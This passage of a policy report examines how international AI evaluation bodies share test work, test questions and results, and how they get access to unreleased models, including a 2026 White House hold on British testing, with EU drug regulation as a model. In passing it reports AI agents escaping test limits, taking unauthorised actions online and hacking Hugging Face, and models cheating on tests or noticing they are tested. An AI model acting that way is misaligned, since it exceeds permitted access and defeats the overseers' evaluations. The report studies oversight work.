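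Elicitation is mostly local work too, because a prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another. The members recommend tuning prompts on one part of a test suite and taking the final score from another, so that the evaluator doesn't fit the prompts to the scored questions. As a rule of thumb, they suggest starting with 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the score. In a suite of 40 tasks, that leaves only 8 to 12 for the score. With ten tasks, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, compared with 15 for all 40. A body with a small suite would do better to tune its prompts on similar tasks from elsewhere. The small samples are also a good reason to pool tasks, because a large suite can be split with less loss of precision.

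Each body also needs people who can check translations and automated judges in its own languages. No software removes that cost.

### Written guidance

Written guidance costs almost nothing to copy. In February 2026 the Network's members published the conclusions of their San Diego meeting. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it.
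- They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly.
- They should check the quality of their results even when resources are limited, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
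- They should estimate uncertainty and design tests with real use in mind.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

The members left five questions open: whether evaluations should start from a risk model (an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm), what to prioritise when money and staff are short, what information to share, how flexible a standard report form should be, and how to test a whole AI product instead of the model inside it. Few competent evaluators would dispute the eight areas of agreement. The open questions matter more for dividing the work, because a body can't plan around its partners' findings unless it knows what they will test and share.

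Shared guidance also gives influence to whoever writes the first draft. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the consensus reflects many of the American center's own efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests. NIST says the center's aims in the Network are to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The July document builds on the same American draft and repeatedly refers readers to it for details. There is little specifically American about keeping good logs or separating tuning questions from scored ones, so the political influence on the methods seems slight. Maintenance is a more practical worry, because other countries now depend on a draft from a center that has stopped publishing its research.

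The July document is for third-party evaluators, meaning those other than the model's developer. It covers tests that software or an automated judge can score, and assumes that the evaluator will use existing ones. The evaluator first defines the ability it wants to measure, then looks through public test suites and reads their questions to check whether they measure it. It fixes the prompts, settings and scoring rules, and starts with small runs to catch faults before the full run. It keeps full logs and records the versions of the model and the code. It then reads failed or odd attempts to find out whether the model misunderstood the task, refused it or cheated, for example by searching for the answers online. If a model mentions that it may be in a test, the evaluator should report this, though a model that doesn't mention it may still have noticed.

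The document does not cover tests of agents, red-teaming (in which testers try to break through a model's safeguards), or studies of human users that measure how much a model helps them compared with, say, an internet search. It also does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results. The members say they started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run these first.

The document is a sensible starting point for a small body. A team with no experience can follow it and avoid mistakes that set the richer institutes back by weeks. But it covers the easier part of the job. Two of the British institute's four early test areas, autonomous action and safeguards, are outside its scope, as are the more realistic hacking tests, which use agents. Questions about chemistry and biology can fit within it, but a small body would still need an expert to interpret the score.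 The members note that many of the practices also apply to agents. They leave open which steps an evaluator with few resources should prioritise and whether a version of a test that needs less computing counts as good practice, and small bodies probably need those answers most.

A companion paper from France's institute covers how to set priorities. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators should first work out what decision the test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should begin with light tests and go deeper only where these find something. This advice is useful for a small office because it can rule out unnecessary tests. For example, if Australia would warn its banks whatever a model scored, it doesn't need to run the test for that purpose.

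However, light tests miss some capabilities. Suppose a model can solve each of five hacking tasks in 10% of attempts. An evaluator who tries each task once has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing no successes, and might then stop testing. A small body could lower this risk by using a better-equipped partner's findings to decide where to look, and saving staff time for the deeper tests.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) covers finished products, which combine a model with company data, filters and tools. A model by itself might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy and an agent might pay out the wrong refund. To test for such failures, evaluators need to recreate the product's tools and filters, write test cases that resemble real use, and find people who know the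 field and the local law. The institute suggests naming some failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and judging the rest against an earlier version of the product, a similar product or human performance.

Countries can share much less of the work of testing particular products. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. According to the foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), participants most often used tests made for the particular product and rarely used off-the-shelf test suites, except to check the safety of content in products for outside users. Sharing tests would therefore save little effort, but there is also less duplication to remove, since a hospital assistant in Nairobi needs different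 tests from one in Seoul. A small body that knows the local language and law may do this testing better than a rich one abroad.

### Test questions

In the earlier example of ten bodies that each do everything themselves, sharing the questions would save most of the staff time. There are four main objections to a common suite, and some have better answers than others.

Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which evaluators call contamination. A model that has seen the answers may repeat them from memory and appear more capable than it is. For example, a model that can solve 40% of new questions and has memorised the answers to 30% of the suite has an expected score of 58%, which is the memorised 30% plus 40% of the remaining 70%. Publishers can add a distinctive piece of text, called a "canary string", to their files to help detect whether a model has trained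 on them, but this doesn't keep the files out of training.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends keeping some questions private, both to get a score that isn't inflated by training on the questions and to compare results on the private and public parts. With 100 questions of equal difficulty in each part, however, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance. The 18-point gap in the example would stand out, but if the model had memorised only 10% of the public questions, the gap would be six points and could easily go unnoticed. The institute also warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of a suite to reduce the problem substantially. It says evaluators are still debating how much to withhold.

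Even private questions don't stay private for long if many bodies use them. A closed model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, so an evaluator has to send the questions there. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of outside testing protect evaluators' secrets poorly. Evaluators can avoid this problem with open-weight models by running them on their own machines. For closed models, it would be safer for one or two bodies to hold the private questions, run them and give their partners the scores, although the partners would then have to trust results from questions they had never seen.

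Another objection is that some questions are dangerous. A suite on biological weapons or cyber-attacks may contain correct answers that would help an attacker, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of holders. If each of ten institutes had an independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The Canadian institute's answer is to give the dangerous material only to vetted recipients who need it, and to tell everybody else how the suite was made and checked, perhaps with harmless invented examples. This is reasonable, but bodies without clearance could then judge only the procedure and not the questions, so only a few countries would share the full suite for these risks.

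Test suites also become saturated, which means that the leading models all score near the top and the suite can no longer separate them. The school mathematics problems in the 2024 pilot had almost reached this point. A shared suite will therefore need replacing, but sharing still saves work, because ten bodies with ten separate suites would have to replace all of them. An old suite can still be useful for testing weaker models, including the small open-weight ones that a public agency might run on its own computers. But somebody has to pay for new questions every time, and the Network's founding text provides no common budget for this.

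Finally, any gap in a shared suite affects everyone who relies on it. If the suite omits a method of fraud that is common in Kenya, none of its users will test for it. Members can add local tasks to a common core, as Kenya did in the third joint exercise, and a second team can write a separate suite for the most serious risks. Both take extra work, and the second deliberately duplicates some of the work that sharing saves. Frequent changes to a suite also make new scores harder to compare with old ones, so the Network's members recommend numbered versions that let a reader trace a score to the exact test that produced it.

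### Results

To use a partner's results, a body needs to know how the partner got them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of a test, the method, the model version and settings, the uncertainty and other limits, and any conflict of interest. They should also describe the questions, including whether the right answers vary by place or over time, as the name of Canada's prime minister does. A standard report form would help small bodies find this information quickly, and the American center has published a template. Canada's institute supports such forms but warns that very rigid ones could encourage gaming.

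It also recommends different levels of detail for different readers. The public would get enough to understand a result but no instructions for misuse. Trusted governments could receive more sensitive material under controls, and developers might need the full details of a weakness to fix it. For example, a method for getting round a model's safeguards could go to Network members over a secure channel but not into a public report.

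In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) looked at the same problem from the position of the two institutes with the most to share. Thurnherr proposes sorting information into three tiers, based on whether it is commercially sensitive and whether it could speed up the development of more capable AI or threaten national security if it leaked.

| Tier | Examples | Sharing with the Network |
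|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Testing software such as Inspect; standards for evaluation and risk management; definitions of AI incidents; lessons on running an institute | By default |
| Uncertain | Early research; detailed test methods; risk forecasts; results from tests of models that are now on the market | Case by case |
| High trust | Results for unreleased models; access to those models; developers' secrets; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Not by default, but perhaps with individual allies |

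Thurnherr also gives reasons for caution about sharing even harmless material. Institutes that avoid all duplication may end up with a "research monoculture", in which nobody checks the dominant method. A strategy also becomes harder to correct once several partners have adopted it. Finally, selecting and sending information takes staff time.

The proposal is a good guide to what the British and American institutes can safely share, but it starts from their interests. A country like Kenya would get the software and standards by default but might never receive the findings about a new model. This is mainly because a developer whose secrets leaked through a third country might stop cooperating with the two institutes. Thurnherr accepts that this risk would matter less if governments gained the power to compel companies to share information.

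Canada's plan is more generous, but it is also only a proposal, and the members' February statement left open what they should share. For now, a government that wants to know about a model before its release still has to make an arrangement with a body that has tested it, or get its own access.

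## Access to unreleased models and the American hold of September 2026

Governments can share findings about an unreleased model only if at least one of them has access to it. Before a closed model is released, evaluators usually reach it through an account on the developer's computers, which the developer can close at any time. The version they test sometimes has weaker safeguards than the one customers get. In September 2026 the White House asked two American developers to keep new models from the British institute, and the institute's early access remained in doubt for more than two weeks.

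### Voluntary and legal routes

In Britain, access depends on the developers' consent. Leading companies have voluntarily let the AI Security Institute test models before release, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to compel them and that only legislation could change this. The institute also signs agreements with individual companies, and it lists a research memorandum with Google DeepMind among its recent work. Such memoranda normally record the parties' intentions without creating obligations that a court could enforce.

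The American institute has a similar arrangement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

In late 2024 the British and American institutes used their access to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together, and they published the results that November. The AI Security Institute dates their evaluation of OpenAI's o1 to 18 December. They tested both models on biology, cyber-attacks and software development, and also tried to get round Claude's safeguards. The institutes ran separate but complementary tests, so neither had to take the other's results on trust. This worked because both companies were willing to deal with both governments at once.

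The European Union has instead given legal powers to its AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand a developer's documents. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk at EU level, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model. The Commission can then demand access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint outside experts to run the tests. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unclear whether the office has yet used this power to obtain a model.

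The power probably doesn't cover most unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice send the office a safety report at about the time of release, but a report is much less useful to a tester than the model. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe. Pre-deployment access therefore remains largely voluntary even in the EU.

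### The hold, by date

The White House had begun to influence access to new models before September. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was using a programme called Gold Eagle to decide which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously chosen these partners themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed this.

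Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1, a new version of its model with strong hacking abilities, without giving it to the British institute. The company wrote that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access, including to international partners. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute didn't have the model.

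On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until the US had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. On 25 September, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

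Anthropic appears to have complied. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic twice did not submit a model to the institute within a month. The press accounts don't establish whether OpenAI withheld its two new models or whether the institute had already seen them, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Neither company objected to the request, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites Politico.

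On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give the British government early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported this without confirmation from the administration or the companies, and interpreted it as a softer American stance on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in November, treat access as restored after 17 days.

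The two newspaper reports appeared seventeen days apart, but the interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when the first report appeared. As far as the public accounts show, the White House imposed the hold through an informal request and later withdrew it, so it could make the same request again.

### Since the reversal

The British government reacted by preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), published on the day of the reversal.

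On 29 November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that AI able to improve itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. None of the passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) concerns access to models, but the warning affects the value of access. If a developer uses an unreleased model to build its successor, some of the risk arises inside the company, and a test shortly before release comes too late to catch it.

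*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Burnham's response of 30 November. He asked developers to be transparent, offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, and opened its expertise to other countries. He also wants an international agreement under which independent experts can check how developers manage risks. The announcement includes new money for testing but does not legally require developers to hand over a model.

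### The argument for an American review first

The official who spoke to Politico gave two reasons for the hold. The US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and the developers were "American companies".

The security argument is serious. A model that is good at hacking may find faults in software that American banks and power companies use. If American agencies see the model first, they can get the worst faults fixed before more people have the means to find them. Each additional organisation with access also increases the chance of a leak or an accident, even if it belongs to a close ally. Agents that the British institute was testing in July took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which gives this concern some support, though the official's reported remarks don't mention the incident. The White House also asked only for a delay, so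 partners may lose little if the American review is quick.

This reasoning fits Mythos 5.1 best, because Anthropic had limited that model to a small group of American organisations. It is much weaker for a model on general sale, which foreign hackers can use as easily as the British government can. The official also said the policy was for American review to come first "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the joint tests of 2024, or with the British institute's chance to test the first Mythos before its release, so the policy is either recent or has had exceptions.

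The developers' nationality is a weaker reason. It gives the US authority over the companies, but other governments also need to protect their banks and power companies from the same models. Politics may also have played a part. Kommersant reports that President Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, although he may not have meant the British institute.

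Delay also has a downside for the US. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities during its pre-deployment evaluations. A developer can fix such faults before launch only if the testers get the model in time. Suppose a developer allows three weeks for outside tests and the American review goes first. If that review takes two weeks, the British institute has one week left, and if it takes all three, the institute first sees the model on launch day. If both bodies test at the same time, as they did in 2024, each has three weeks. A rule that puts the US first to protect American systems therefore leaves the British institute enough time to find faults only if the American review is short or the developer starts the process earlier.

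### What other evaluation bodies lost

Bloomberg, cited by Stan, describes the British institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. That funding pays for staff, computing and good test suites, which make developers more willing to cooperate, but it does not give the institute a right to access their models.

Any body that relied on the British institute's findings had even less protection. According to the AI Security Institute, the British and Australian institutes agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and work together on good practice in evaluation. Australia couldn't learn anything about Mythos 5.1 through this agreement while the British institute had no access to the model. To get early findings from Britain, Australia needed the developer to give the British institute the model, the White House to allow it, and the institute to share what it found. The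 agreement could help only with the last step.

Partners could not count on the American center to fill the gap by sending them its own findings while they waited. The center has stopped publishing its research, and none of its partners can require it to share anything.

A similar hold would do more damage if members specialised than the 2026 hold did. If the British institute led on cyber-attacks for the whole Network, a request from Washington could leave every member except the US without early findings on that risk. The others might also have no cyber specialists left to test the model once it was released.

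### Remedies

One remedy is for more governments to give themselves legal powers. Members of Parliament had raised this before the hold became public. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked the AI minister in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. Her immediate concern was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

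A British law requiring companies to submit models to the institute, backed by fines, might have changed the outcome in September. The companies had no legal duty to give the institute access, so they could grant an informal American request without penalty. The threat of fines would have given them a reason to refuse. But the US could have replaced its request with a binding order, and an American company facing conflicting orders would probably obey its own government. A law that applied only to models on sale in Britain would also not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. To cover such a model, Parliament would have to regulate what companies do before they sell anything in the country, which would be difficult to enforce against a foreign developer.

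Legal power also depends on the size of the market. A developer can't easily abandon the EU, but it might well decide that Kenya's market is not worth an extra test. Smaller countries could benefit from the EU's powers, since the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with it. However, an institute without regulatory powers might not qualify, and most of the information would concern models already on the market.

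An access agreement among several governments could deal with the September problem more directly, provided that the US joined it. An agreement between Britain, Canada and Australia alone would not stop the White House from making another request. If the US joined, the agreement could limit the length of the American review and require the US to share urgent findings during it. If Washington feared leaks, British testers could work on American premises. Small bodies would benefit most from a term allowing testers to pass their conclusions to other members, because only a few countries are likely to get the models themselves. In return, the US would have a second team checking its results.

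Such an agreement would be easier to break than a law, and the hold shows how quickly American policy can change. It would also take time: Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and hopes to conclude an AI compact there, but the leaders don't meet until that November. The G20 also includes China, which the US is unlikely to accept as a partner in testing unreleased American models. A G20 compact could establish the principle of independent checks, while a smaller group of allies worked out who gets access.

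Evaluation bodies can test open-weight models without waiting for any agreement. Once an institute has downloaded a model's files, neither the developer nor the White House can take them back, and a partner with enough computing power can repeat the tests on the same files. The drawback is that open-weight models lag behind closed ones, by four to seven months on cyber tasks according to the British institute. Even four months is about seven times the 17 days between the two newspaper reports. A government that tested only open-weight models would learn what attackers can soon run on their own computers, but very little about the newest closed models or their safeguards.

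Evaluation bodies can also do more of the work that needs no early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help build a domestic industry of firms that test AI systems. The institute would develop Inspect, its testing software, into a common standard, and it would set requirements for firms that evaluate models used in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify the firms that met them. They also recommend research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They think Britain could be an honest broker in this research because the institute belongs to neither AI superpower.

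They acknowledge that the industry role would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate, and warn against overstretching its technical staff. A smaller body could choose more modest work of the same kind, such as testing products after release or checking automated judges in its own languages. All of this work would continue during another hold. But a minister couldn't use it to find out, before a new closed model goes on sale, whether the model can hack into the country's banks.

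## How the European Union's drug regulators divide assessments

A company can't sell a new medicine in the European Union until regulators have examined the company's evidence, so drug regulators don't have to ask for access as AI evaluation bodies do. Like AI evaluation bodies, though, they are very unequal in size. More than 50 national agencies regulate medicines for people and animals in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and the smaller ones couldn't examine every new medicine alone. The EU's European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates the work and draws its assessors from the national agencies.

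This system took thirty years to build. Broich and Löbker (2025), in *Towards a Unified European View of Clinical Evidence*, trace it to a 1965 directive that made proof of quality, safety and efficacy a common condition for approving medicines. A 1975 directive created a committee of national experts and a procedure for using one state's approval in others. But the committee's opinions were not binding, and states objected so often that the procedure saved little work. The central procedure, with a single decision for the whole EU, began in 1995. It first covered biotechnology products, partly because some states lacked the expertise to assess them properly or quickly enough.

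### One medicine in the central procedure

An application to sell a new cancer drug goes to the European Medicines Agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use. In 2025 the committee had one member from each of the 27 EU states, one each from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and five additional experts in fields such as biostatistics, according to *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026).

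The committee appoints a lead assessor and a second assessor (in EU terms, a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur) from two different countries. Members nominate themselves with a team from their agency, and the committee chooses among them based on their expertise and experience with similar products. In this example, it picks the Swedish agency as lead assessor and the Portuguese agency as second assessor.

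The company has already run the clinical trials, so the two agencies review its data instead of producing their own. Each writes a separate report and lists its concerns. Both use the same EMA template, the *Rapporteur day 80 critical assessment report*, which ran to 109 pages in its 2021 version. If the assessors doubt the data, they can recommend inspecting the factory or a trial site.

The other agencies then review both reports. The Dutch agency, for example, evaluates the drug and the two assessments before each committee discussion, even when it has no lead role, according to *Assessing the credibility of a drug's effects*. The committee also names peer reviewers to check whether the two teams' reasoning is sound. After all these people meet, the two reports are combined into one.

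EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* sets out most of the time limits in the table. These limits count only "active" days, because the clock stops while the company answers questions. With these pauses, an assessment usually takes about a year.

| Active day | Step |
|---|---|
| By day 80 | The lead and second assessors finish their separate reports |
| By day 120 | The committee adopts a single report with questions, which the company usually has three months to answer |
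| By day 180 | The committee adopts an updated report, usually with more questions, which the company has about a month to answer |
| By day 210 | The committee adopts its opinion |
| Up to 67 days later | The European Commission makes the decision |

The committee usually decides by consensus. If it can't, an opinion needs an absolute majority of the members. With one vote for each EU state and each of the five additional experts, that would be 17 of 32. EMA publishes the names of the members who disagreed and their reasons.

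If the company disagrees with the opinion, it has 15 days to ask for a re-examination. The committee then appoints a different lead and second assessor, who have up to 60 active days to reconsider the disputed points using the original evidence. This protects the company better against a mistake by the first two teams than against one by the committee, which also adopts the final opinion.

The European Commission then makes a decision that legally binds all EU states. It can depart from the committee's opinion, but has to explain why. If Austria's member voted against the cancer drug and lost, the company can still sell it in Austria. The national agencies therefore accept a common decision as well as common data and a common assessment. A state can suspend a medicine on its own territory if it sees an urgent danger, but the EU then decides the matter for all states.

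Each state still sets the drug's price and decides whether its health system will pay for it, but since January 2025 states have had to consider a joint EU assessment of the clinical evidence on some new medicines. Broich and Löbker note that approval and pricing decisions use largely the same evidence to answer different questions. In Germany, for instance, the regulator judges whether a drug is safe and effective, and the pricing assessment measures how much better it is than existing treatment.

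The central procedure saves a great deal of work even with all its checks. Suppose a full assessment takes ten staff-months and a review of another agency's assessment takes one. If all 27 agencies did full assessments, the work would take 270 staff-months, whereas two full assessments and 25 reviews would take 45. Replacing the second full assessment with a review would save only nine more, so it is worth having a second team read the whole file.

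The EU is about to shorten the procedure. The European Parliament approved a reform of the pharmaceutical laws on 25 November 2026, and the new regulation and directive enter into force on 23 December, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). Most provisions apply from December 2028. The reform will cut the scientific assessment from 210 active days to 180 and leave EMA with two committees for human medicines, one for approvals and one for safety, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026). The Commission originally proposed cutting its own stage as well, from 67 days to 46, according to Berntgen's *New regulations for the centralised procedure* (2024).

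Having fewer committees should reduce repeated discussions of the same drug. EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines, welcomes much of the reform but worries that EMA will lose its permanent group of paediatric experts. The general agencies may not be able to replace that knowledge quickly when a difficult case arises.

### Paying the assessors

The company pays EMA a fee, and EMA pays the national agencies for their part of the work. In 2024 it paid them €177.10 million, 15% more than in 2023, according to EMA's *Annual Report 2024*. That was about 35% of EMA's revenue and included payments for monitoring the safety of medicines after approval. The system depends very little on general taxation. Fees and charges supplied about 89% of EMA's budget in 2023, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council and Parliament strike deal on a sustainable and flexible fee system*.

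Since 1 January 2025, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/568* (2024) has based both the company's fee and the payment to the agencies on estimated costs. The EU pays a single rate for each type of work, whichever country does it. Sweden and Portugal would each receive the standard amount for its role in assessing the cancer drug, even if Swedish salaries were much higher.

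A single rate gives agencies in cheaper countries a good reason to seek lead roles, while agencies in expensive countries may not recover their costs. But an agency is paid for an assessment only if the committee appoints it. The committee is less likely to choose small agencies with little experience, so payment by itself could reinforce the existing inequality.

Payment by companies also creates a possible conflict of interest, because an agency might be lenient with a company that brings it business. The central procedure limits this risk by having the company pay EMA and the committee choose the assessors, so a company can't reward a lenient agency by sending it the next application.

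### One state assesses for several others

Many medicines, including most generics, reach the market by other routes. A company that wants to sell a generic in Portugal, Austria and Poland can use the decentralised procedure. It asks one of the three, say Portugal, to act as reference state, and Portugal has 120 days to write a draft assessment report. Austria and Poland then have 90 days to approve it. If Portugal has already authorised the medicine, the company uses the mutual recognition procedure instead, and Portugal has 90 days to provide an up-to-date report. Austria and Poland again have 90 days to approve it.

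Each state issues its own authorisation but has little freedom to refuse. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a state can object only on the ground of a potential serious risk to public health, and it must give detailed reasons. Under guidance the Commission issued in 2006, such a risk requires a significant probability of serious harm, such as death, admission to hospital or lasting disability. Austria can't reject the medicine just because its own experts would have preferred a longer trial.

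If Austria objects, the dispute goes to a coordination group of all the member states, which has 60 days to reach agreement. If the group fails, EMA's committee examines the question, normally within another 60 days, and the Commission then makes a decision that binds every state involved. Poland can authorise the medicine in the meantime if it has accepted Portugal's report. The main improvement on the 1975 procedure is that an objection now leads to a binding decision.

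These procedures cost less than the central one because there is no second lead team. They also give the company more influence, since it chooses the reference state. National agencies set their own fees for this work, and an agency that wants more business can offer shorter queues, which is useful, but it can also build a reputation for asking few questions, which is dangerous. The other states' right to object is therefore an important check on the reference state, but it works only if they have staff who can read the report critically.

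### How evenly the work is shared

The national agencies have never shared the lead roles equally, and Britain's departure from the EU gives an idea of the imbalance. In April 2018, EMA announced that it had reassigned more than 370 medicines for which the two British agencies, one for human and one for veterinary medicines, had been lead or second assessor. If the 28 member states had shared these two roles equally, each would have assessed one medicine in 14. Britain's share would then have reached 370 only if the EU had centrally approved more than 5,000 medicines, several times the real number.

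EMA divided the British agencies' medicines among agencies in the other 27 member states, Iceland and Norway, taking account of their expertise and the work each medicine required. The British agencies were to remain responsible until the UK's planned departure at the end of March 2019, so their successors had nearly a year to take over. It also helped the new teams that another agency had already worked on most of the medicines as lead or second assessor, and that all of the assessments followed a common format.

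Brexit still disrupted EMA's other work. The agency had to move from London to Amsterdam, and at the end of 2018 it stopped publishing the clinical data behind newly approved medicines to keep its essential tasks going. The pandemic prolonged the interruption, and EMA resumed publication for new non-COVID medicines only in 2023. The reassignment kept every medicine under supervision, but we can't tell from that whether the new assessors were as good as the old ones.

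EMA has tried to involve smaller agencies through multinational assessment teams, which began in 2013. A lead assessor can include experts from other countries, so an agency with one good toxicologist can contribute to an assessment it could not carry out alone. If the Estonian agency lacked a statistician, for example, it could still lead an assessment by borrowing one from Belgium.

The evidence that these teams broaden participation is better than the evidence that they reduce inequality. EMA's map of appointments for new human medicines in 2024 includes 26 countries, some as small as Malta, Estonia and Iceland, but it counts countries that only contributed team members as well as those that led. EMA says the teams make better use of expertise, but it doesn't report how many agencies that started as contributors later became lead assessors, which would be a better test of whether the teams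 build lasting ability.

The agencies also specialise to some extent. According to EMA's *Key achievements in 2025*, centres of excellence now lead on particular groups of diseases or regulatory problems, and other agencies learn from them. EMA says that work-sharing and simpler templates have freed up assessors' time, but gives no figures. It also runs joint training for assessors, which Broich and Löbker consider one of the main sources of trust between the agencies. Their view draws on experience but is hardly independent, since both work for the German regulator and Broich sits on EMA's management board.

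### Factory inspections in the EU and the United States

The EU's agencies share a legal system and a court. The EU and the United States, which have neither in common, took 21 years to start relying on each other's inspections of drug factories. Without an agreement, an American inspector might visit a factory in Italy soon after an Italian inspector had checked the same production lines for similar faults.

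The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that included an annex on these inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first had to determine whether each national inspectorate in the EU was equivalent to its own. The annex allowed three years for this, but the FDA didn't finish in time, and the annex never took full effect. The FDA's task was much larger than the Europeans', because the EU had 15 members, each with at least one inspectorate, while the Europeans had only the FDA to assess. Ten more countries joined the EU in 2004.

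The second attempt began in 2014, two years after Congress had given the FDA clear authority to recognise foreign inspections. European inspectorates were already auditing one another, and FDA staff now joined these audits as observers. The FDA staff examined whether each inspectorate had the necessary legal powers, rules against conflicts of interest, trained inspectors and sound inspection reports. This let the FDA use much of the Europeans' own checking instead of designing a separate audit for every country. European officials also assessed the FDA.

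The two sides signed a revised annex in 2017 that changed the test for recognition. The FDA now had to find that an inspectorate could carry out inspections that met American requirements, even if its procedures differed from the FDA's. Recognition could also begin before the FDA had assessed every inspectorate. It started on 1 November 2017 with eight countries: Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The FDA added the others in stages, ending with Slovakia on 11 July 2019, four days before the deadline.

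Malta's place in the first group shows that a small inspectorate can prove its competence, which is encouraging for small AI evaluation bodies. But the agreement covers a fairly narrow task, which is checking factories against written manufacturing standards. Each side can still inspect a factory in the other's territory if it has a reason. The FDA and the EU also still decide separately which medicines to approve, so neither has to accept the other's judgement about acceptable risk.

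### What the AI Network lacks

Shared law, payment for the work, a second assessor and a way to settle disputes made the EU's division of work possible. The law may be the hardest of these for the Network to copy. It requires companies to submit their evidence, holds every agency to the same standard and makes the result binding. The Network's founding text does none of this, and most of the Network's members have no power over developers. The FDA agreement shows that two governments can cooperate without a common legal system, but it still needed authority from Congress and a treaty annex.

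The Network also has no shared fund to pay a member for testing done for the others. If the British institute spends six staff-months on a cyber evaluation that nine partners use, Britain bears nearly the whole cost. A poorer member such as Kenya could not afford to lead on those terms. A charge on developers could pay for the work, as fees do in the EU, but a voluntary charge would make the testers dependent on the companies' goodwill. A safer arrangement would be for developers to pay into a common fund and for members to choose the testers.

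Adding a second assessor would require no new law, and the Network's 2024 pilot showed how useful another team can be. However, the Network has no rule requiring a second assessment, and one would cost more than it does in the EU. Portugal's assessors can work from a copy of the company's file, but a second AI team needs access to the model and has to pay for its own runs.

The Network has no procedure for disputes either. This has mattered little so far because its members make no joint decisions. When Canada's reviewers found that a supposedly harmful copyright request was legal in their country, they could simply record the problem. If members began to rely on one lead assessor's finding that a model gives attackers substantial help, they would need a way to handle disagreement. They could start with EMA's practice of publishing dissent. A body that rejected the finding would attach its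 reasons to the report, and other governments could consider them before acting.

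## How drug regulators of unequal size rely on one another

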